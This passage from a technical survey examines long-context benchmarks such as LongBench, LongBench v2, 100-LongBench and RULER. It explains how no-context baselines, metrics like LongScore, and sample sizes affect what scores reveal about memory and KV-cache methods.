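Repeated searching should help when one result contains the words needed for the next search. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) tests this on *LongBench v2*. Llama 3.1 70B scored 30 when it read the input directly, 25 with a single search and 33 when it could search interactively. The percentages in the detailed results are consistent with a sample of 100 questions. With four options per question, guessing on a sample that size would usually score between 17 and 33, so these results can't establish that repeated searching helps.

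The paper's results on the older LongBench tasks are more informative. It gives three scores for each dataset, apparently for LongBench-E's three length bands:

| Dataset | Direct reading | Single search | Interactive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassageCount | 36, 36, 32 | 0, 0, 0 | 27, 14, 6 |
| HotpotQA | 58.9, 71.2, 76.4 | 65.0, 61.6, 63.1 | 61.9, 51.0, 55.9 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | 57.3, 51.8, 65.0 | 51.7, 48.7, 55.9 | 47.7, 43.0, 58.5 |
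| GovReport | 34.9, 35.0, 31.8 | 32.6, 30.7, 27.3 | 29.9, 27.0, 25.3 |

PassageCount works as intended here because the base model is strong enough to get a third of the answers right. A single search never produces the correct count, and interactive searching recovers less as the number of passages grows. Surprisingly, interactive searching does worse than a single search on HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts, so being able to search again evidently does not ensure that a model searches for the right thing.

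Much of the newer work on external memory uses tests other than LongBench and ∞Bench. *MemOnce* (2026) presents a model that compresses earlier text and compares it with RAG on 500 HotpotQA questions, over 9,848 passages totaling about 1.35 million tokens. The four-billion-parameter version scores 59.4, against 52.2 for RAG. The paper also reports how much of each score depends on the memory, which makes the comparison easier to interpret than most on LongBench. Without the memory, the same model would score 19.6. RAG does better on one of the paper's five conversation tests, LongMemEval, because it supplies the original wording.

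*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory modules for AI agents on questions about text-adventure games they had played. Compared with putting the game history in the prompt, the best module, A-MEM, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8 to 51.4 and that of Qwen3-32B from 44.9 to 51.9. GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the test, scored 49.7 with the history in its prompt and 49.9 with A-MEM. The weaker models gained most, as they did on LongBench in 2023.

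Part of that gain comes from trick questions about events that never happened, on which A-MEM raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 49.1 to 88.7. A module that fails to find an event answers correctly when the event did not occur, just as a method that loses a passage can correctly reply "unanswerable" on Qasper. On the other six types of question, Qwen2.5's mean accuracy rose only from 40.0 to 45.3, and GPT-5.1's fell from 48.2 to 46.5.

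## What a high score shows about reading long inputs

A model can answer some questions correctly without reading the document, because it may know the answers from training. Scores on long inputs therefore depend on prior knowledge and general ability as well as reading, and a memory method mainly affects the reading.

### Answers from memory

In 2023, Bai and colleagues gave three models the questions from LongBench's eight QA datasets without the documents. Each cell shows the score without the documents, then the score with them.

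| Dataset | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | Llama2-7B-chat-4k | ChatGLM2-6B-32k |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 4.7, 23.6 | 7.9, 18.7 | 8.9, 21.1 |
| Qasper | 12.4, 43.3 | 12.5, 19.2 | 14.2, 31.5 |
| MultiFieldQA-en | 15.7, 52.3 | 16.4, 36.8 | 12.5, 46.2 |
| MultiFieldQA-zh | 10.9, 61.2 | 5.1, 11.9 | 20.4, 51.6 |
| HotpotQA | 31.7, 51.6 | 25.5, 25.4 | 17.0, 45.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.9, 37.7 | 28.2, 32.8 | 19.9, 34.0 |
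| MuSiQue | 15.0, 26.9 | 9.8, 9.4 | 7.7, 21.9 |
| DuReader | 17.1, 28.7 | 2.6, 5.2 | 16.9, 37.6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 on HotpotQA without the documents and 51.6 with them, so it could get about three-fifths of its score without reading them. On 2WikiMultihopQA the share was about three-quarters. Both datasets use Wikipedia, a common source of training data. To avoid leaks, LongBench took items from the test sets of public datasets, except for VCSUM, whose test set was too small. This helps against memorized questions, but a model trained on Wikipedia may still have learned the facts.

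Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 25.4 on HotpotQA with the truncated documents, no better than without them, so the score is not evidence that the model read them. Without that comparison, the score could be mistaken for weak reading.

Bai and colleagues suggest subtracting the score a model gets without the context from its ordinary score. Ranking models by this difference can change their order. On the four multi-document datasets, GPT-3.5 averages 36.2 and ChatGLM2 averages 34.7, but the documents raise GPT-3.5's average by 13 points and ChatGLM2's by 19.

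The difference between a model's scores with and without the context is also an imperfect measure of reading, because a model that can answer more questions without it has less to gain. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 could have gained at most 68 points and ChatGLM2 at most 83. No-context scores also include credit for lucky guesses, such as "unanswerable" on Qasper, and partial credit for sharing a few words with a long reference answer.

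Refusals to answer cause the opposite error, making the documents look more helpful than they are. In the no-context test for *LongBench v2*, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-Plus each got only 2 of the 33 questions about structured data right, while guessing would get about 8, probably because they declined to choose an option.

When every method in a table uses the same base model, subtracting one no-context score from all of them changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. It does show how serious a loss is. The share of the documents' contribution that a method keeps is

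$$\frac{s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{no context}}}{s_{\text{full context}}-s_{\text{no context}}}$$

If a method lowered GPT-3.5's HotpotQA score from 51.6 to 45.6, it would keep 88% of the score but only 70% of the points that the documents added. Llama 2 scored 0.1 points lower on HotpotQA with the documents than without them, so a claim that a method "preserved" its accuracy there would be meaningless.

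A no-context test can also miss memorization, because a model may recall a plot only after recognizing the text, even in ∞Bench's novels, where the names are changed. LongBench's questions and answers have been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them directly. The no-context scores above are therefore weak evidence about Llama 3.1 8B or anything newer. Repeating the test on the eight QA datasets takes only 1,550 short prompts.

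### Base ability and reading ability

One model may beat another on long inputs simply because it is better at the task at any length. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that LongBench scores depend partly on how well a model follows instructions. Scores also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Chen and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet scores 56.1 on LongBench Pro when it answers directly and 69.9 when it reasons first, with the same documents. Qwen3-4B with reasoning (40.8) slightly beats Qwen3-32B without it (40.3).

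LongBench-E lets testers compare scores across three length bands, but each band has different questions. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester set the length. Its eight tasks cover key and passage retrieval, counting, question answering and summarization. To build a 128K-token QA item, for example, a program takes an article with its question, adds other articles until the total is just under the target, and shuffles all the articles. A filter removes questions that the model answers well without any context, and a language model judges the answers and summaries.

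When all items are the same length, a fixed token budget also covers the same share of each. Yang and colleagues note that this share varies on LongBench.

The longer QA items add surrounding text but keep the same evidence, so the extra length makes the evidence harder to find without requiring the model to combine more facts. A question such as "Which dataset did they use?" could become ambiguous among 20 research papers unless the prompt identifies the right one.

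To separate reading from base ability, the paper proposes a metric called LongScore. Base ability is a model's mean score at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens, and LongScore is the relative change from that level at a longer length $l$:

$$\text{Base}=\frac{S_{2K}+S_{4K}+S_{6K}}{3},\qquad \text{LongScore}_l=\frac{S_l-\text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

Yang and colleagues also calculated LongScore from older *RULER* scores, using the 4K score as the base. Llama 3.1 70B falls from 96.5 at 4K to 66.6 at 128K, so its LongScore at 128K is (66.6 − 96.5)/96.5, or −31%. Yi-34B falls from 93.3 to 77.3, for a LongScore of −17%. Llama has the higher average score from 8K to 128K (88.2 against 86.3), but Yi has the better average LongScore (−7.5% against −8.6%).

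The rankings on 100-LongBench itself change more:

| Model | Base ability | Average score, 8K to 128K | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The average score ranks the models in the same order as their base ability. LongScore ranks Llama 3.1 8B first and places both Qwen models behind a one-billion-parameter model whose average score is half theirs. LongScore measures how well a model maintains its base ability as inputs get longer, which is useful for studying ways to extend a context window. Someone choosing a model to read contracts still needs the raw score at the relevant length.

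Yang and colleagues argue that LongScore also separates methods more clearly. For example, NTK leads position interpolation (PI), another way of rescaling position numbers, by 2 points on the average score and by 9 on LongScore. But both base scores are about 19, so dividing by them turns each point of difference into about five, including points that are due to chance. PI is slightly ahead at all four shorter lengths, so NTK's whole lead comes from the longest inputs, where PI's score falls to 0.4.

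LongScore can be misleading for memory methods because it compares each method with its own score on short inputs. Suppose a model with its full cache scores 50 on short inputs and 40 at 64K tokens. Method A scores 50 and 38, a LongScore of −24%, and method B scores 40 and 34, a LongScore of −15%. B looks more robust although it scores lower at both lengths. Dividing each method's score by the full-cache score at the same length avoids this problem. At 64K tokens, A keeps 95% of the full-cache score and B keeps 85%.

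### LongBench v2

*LongBench v2* has 503 multiple-choice questions in English, on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. The questions are meant to be ones that a model can't answer from memory or by finding one sentence. The table shows the six categories, with GPT-4o's scores as an example.

| Category | Questions | Median words | Human accuracy | GPT-4o, no document | GPT-4o, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
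| Single-document QA | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | 40.0 | 48.6 |
| Multi-document QA | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | 25.6 | 44.0 |
| Long in-context learning | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | 32.1 | 58.0 |
| Dialogue history | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| Code repositories | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| Structured data | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | 18.2 | 51.5 |
| All | 503 | 54,000 | 53.7% | 33.1 | 50.1 |

Long in-context learning includes tasks such as translating a little-known language using a vocabulary book. For all categories, 97 annotators supplied documents they had read or used and wrote a four-option question about each. Three language models then tried every question, and the annotator had to revise any that all three models answered correctly or that a human reviewer answered correctly within three minutes.

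The reviewers could search the documents but were allowed to give up after 15 minutes, so their score of 53.7% is a poor guide to what people can do with more time. The 192 "easy" questions are the ones they answered correctly within ten minutes, so their score on those is 100% by definition. On the other 311 they scored 25.1%, about the same as guessing. At launch in December 2024, GPT-4o scored highest among models that answered directly, with 50.1%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%.

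In the paper's own retrieval experiment, the testers split each text into chunks of 512 tokens, used the question and its options as the search query, and gave the model between 4 and 256 chunks in their original order. Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus scored higher with 32K tokens of retrieved text than with the document itself, cut to fit a 128K window. Qwen gained 4.1 points. GPT-4o's best retrieval score, with 256 chunks, was 0.6 points below its score without retrieval.

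The results don't show that the questions need the whole text, although the paper concludes that retrieval alone cannot solve them. Qwen and GLM-4-Plus matched or beat their ordinary reading scores with retrieved text that filled only a quarter of the window. GPT-4o answered only three fewer questions correctly with retrieval than with ordinary reading. With 256 chunks, retrieval can supply 131,072 tokens, enough for the entire text in more than half the cases, so it was often nearly identical to ordinary reading.

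Scores have risen slowly since then. On the official *LongBench v2* leaderboard, whose newest entries are from July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 63.3. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, listed these results alongside MRCR v2, a test that hides eight similar items in a conversation of up to 256K tokens and asks for one of them:

| Model | LongBench v2 | MRCR v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.1 | 83.2 |
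| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.3 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 65.3 | 86.7 |

The test still separates these models from those of 2024, but it can't reliably rank them against each other, because the first and last models differ by only 19 questions and each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The order on MRCR v2 is quite different, with Opus last, so neither test measures long-input ability in general.

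Scores should still have room to improve. The benchmark's makers checked 70 questions and found 68 completely correct, which suggests a maximum score of around 97%. But with so small a sample, the true error rate could be nearly 10%, and rejecting questions that models answer correctly tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys.

Small models score too low on this test for it to show much difference between methods. Llama 3.1 8B scores 30.0 with the documents and 25.8 without them, so a method that discarded the entire document would lower its score by only 4.2 points. Always answering C would do about as well as Llama does, because C is the correct option for about 30% of the questions. Matching full attention on this test with Llama 3.1 8B is therefore almost no evidence that a method can handle long inputs.

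Papers also change the test in ways that affect memory comparisons. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stores information by adjusting a small set of extra weights while the model reads. The paper caps inputs at 32K tokens, less than half the length of the median text. It reports a 5.5% gain on code repositories with an 8B model, which is at most about three of the 50 questions.

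Two other papers leave out some questions. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) excludes texts over 128K tokens, counted with each model's own tokenizer. Different models therefore get slightly different tests, so the paper compares methods only on the same model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for all 503 questions and for a filtered set of 416. The filter removes 40% of the code questions and none of the dialogue questions, so the two averages weight the categories differently.

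Comparing a model's scores across length groups also doesn't show how well it handles longer texts, because the mix of tasks differs between groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 67.2 on texts under 32,000 words, 56.3 on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words and 71.0 on longer ones. The benchmark's makers advise comparing models only within a group.

### The older suites with current models

Some LongBench and ∞Bench tasks have become less useful as tests than others over time. This table compares scores from earlier sections. Different groups ran the tests, so only large differences between scores mean much.

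| Current use | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | PassageRetrieval, PassKey, Number, TriviaQA; En.MC for strong models | Llama 3.1 8B scores 97.7 on PassageRetrieval-en, and Gemini 1.5 Pro has reached 90.8 on En.MC |
| Metric hides differences | GovReport, MultiNews, QMSum, En.Sum | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and Llama 3.1 70B both score 26.7 on MultiNews |
| Room in both directions | HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Qasper, NarrativeQA, En.QA | The same two models score 26.9 and 44.6 on MuSiQue |
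| Too hard for many 8B models | PassageCount, Code.Debug, Math.Calc | Llama 3.1 8B scores 22.6 on Code.Debug, about the same as guessing |

Tasks with scores near the maximum can still reveal a drop in performance, but the third row is the most useful for comparing methods, provided the tester also measures scores without the context.

Method papers keep using LongBench. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (November 2026), for example, tests on the usual 16 datasets. One likely reason is to compare results with earlier papers, although many of the scores aren't actually comparable because papers differ in their prompts and averaging. Another is which models researchers have access to. A KV-cache method needs a model whose internals they can change, which rules out closed models, and an 8B model with a long cache fits on one data-centre chip.

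There is also a statistical reason to test memory in Llama 3.1 8B on the older, easier LongBench. The model averages about 50 on the suite's 16 datasets, so its score has plenty of room to fall when a method discards the wrong tokens. Its score on *LongBench v2* has almost no room to fall. The older suite provides little information about the leading models of 2026, however.

### Tests that fill particular gaps

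*RULER* generates artificial tasks at any length, so it shows at what length a method starts to fail. Some of its tasks depend on the whole input, such as finding the most common words, where Hwang's oracle showed a clear loss. The strongest models nearly solve *RULER*. Wizwand's *Long-context Language Modeling on Composite Suite*, a page that collects published results, lists the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 at 97.7 in March 2026. Three versions of the IndexCache method score between 97.3 and 97.6 with the same model.

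HELMET (2024) offers more realistic tasks at chosen lengths and uses a language model to judge some of the answers. In Yang and colleagues' summary of its results, Gemini 1.5 Flash falls from 59.6 at the shortest length to 50.7 at the longest, while Pro falls from 59.5 to 54.1. Controlled length is useful here because an average would show a small difference between the models but not that it comes from length. These are 2024 models, so their scores are an illustration rather than a current standard.

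NoLiMa (2025) is a needle test whose questions share almost no words with the hidden sentence, so the model has to connect the two by meaning. Shared wording matters for any method that searches, as the reworded PassKey questions showed for RAG. A method that does well on ordinary needle tests may be relying on matching words.

LongBench Pro is the best benchmark for measuring how much of a document a method preserves. Its 1,500 items use real English and Chinese texts, divided equally among six lengths from 8K to 256K tokens. Current models score 7 to 11 points lower on the tasks labeled as needing the full text, but those tasks also differ from the others in subject and metric. A comparison of memory methods can avoid that confound by measuring how far each method scores below the full cache on the same tasks, then checking whether the drop is larger on the full-text tasks.

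The best model in Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 73.4 overall. Its score falls only from 74.5 at 8K tokens to 71.8 at 256K, so most of its errors have little to do with length. Five models, including the four that then scored highest, drafted the questions and reference answers. Human checking reduces the risk that this favored them, and any such bias hardly matters when all the methods share a base model. Scores also depend on which base model is used. Llama 3.1 8B scores 21.1, while Qwen3-8B scores 33.4 answering directly and 44.3 with reasoning.

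Newer work makes tasks harder without making them longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic inputs of 128K tokens and LongBench-derived inputs of up to 365K. The closed models do well on several of the basic versions, but every model's scores fall sharply as the difficulty rises. These results and Gemini's nearly level scores on LongBench Pro suggest that the number of tokens is no longer the main obstacle for leading models at these lengths.

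### Choosing a test for a memory method

Before choosing a test, it helps to run the base model on it with the full document and again without it. The gap between the two scores is the most a method can lose by discarding the document. If the gap is only a few points, the test can't show whether the method works.

| Question about the method | Test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the implementation work? | PassageRetrieval-en and PassKey | The full-cache score matches published ones |
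| Does it pick the right tokens in ordinary documents? | LongBench's English QA datasets | No-context scores, and the share of each input that the budget covers |
| At what length does it start to fail? | *RULER*, 100-LongBench or HELMET | The full-cache score at each length |
| Does it let a model read beyond its window? | ∞Bench's retrieval tasks and novels, reported separately | Whether the baseline read a truncated input |
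| Does it keep information from the whole text? | *RULER*'s common-words task and LongBench Pro's full-text tasks | The base model can do the task with a full cache |
| Can it find evidence that shares no words with the question? | NoLiMa | The full-context score on the same questions |
| Can it collect many facts at once? | Text2JSON | Exact matches for each field |
| Does it still work for a second question? | SCBench | Scores for later questions, separately from the first |
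| Does it preserve a strong model's reasoning over long texts? | *LongBench v2* | A base model far above its no-context score, and untruncated texts |
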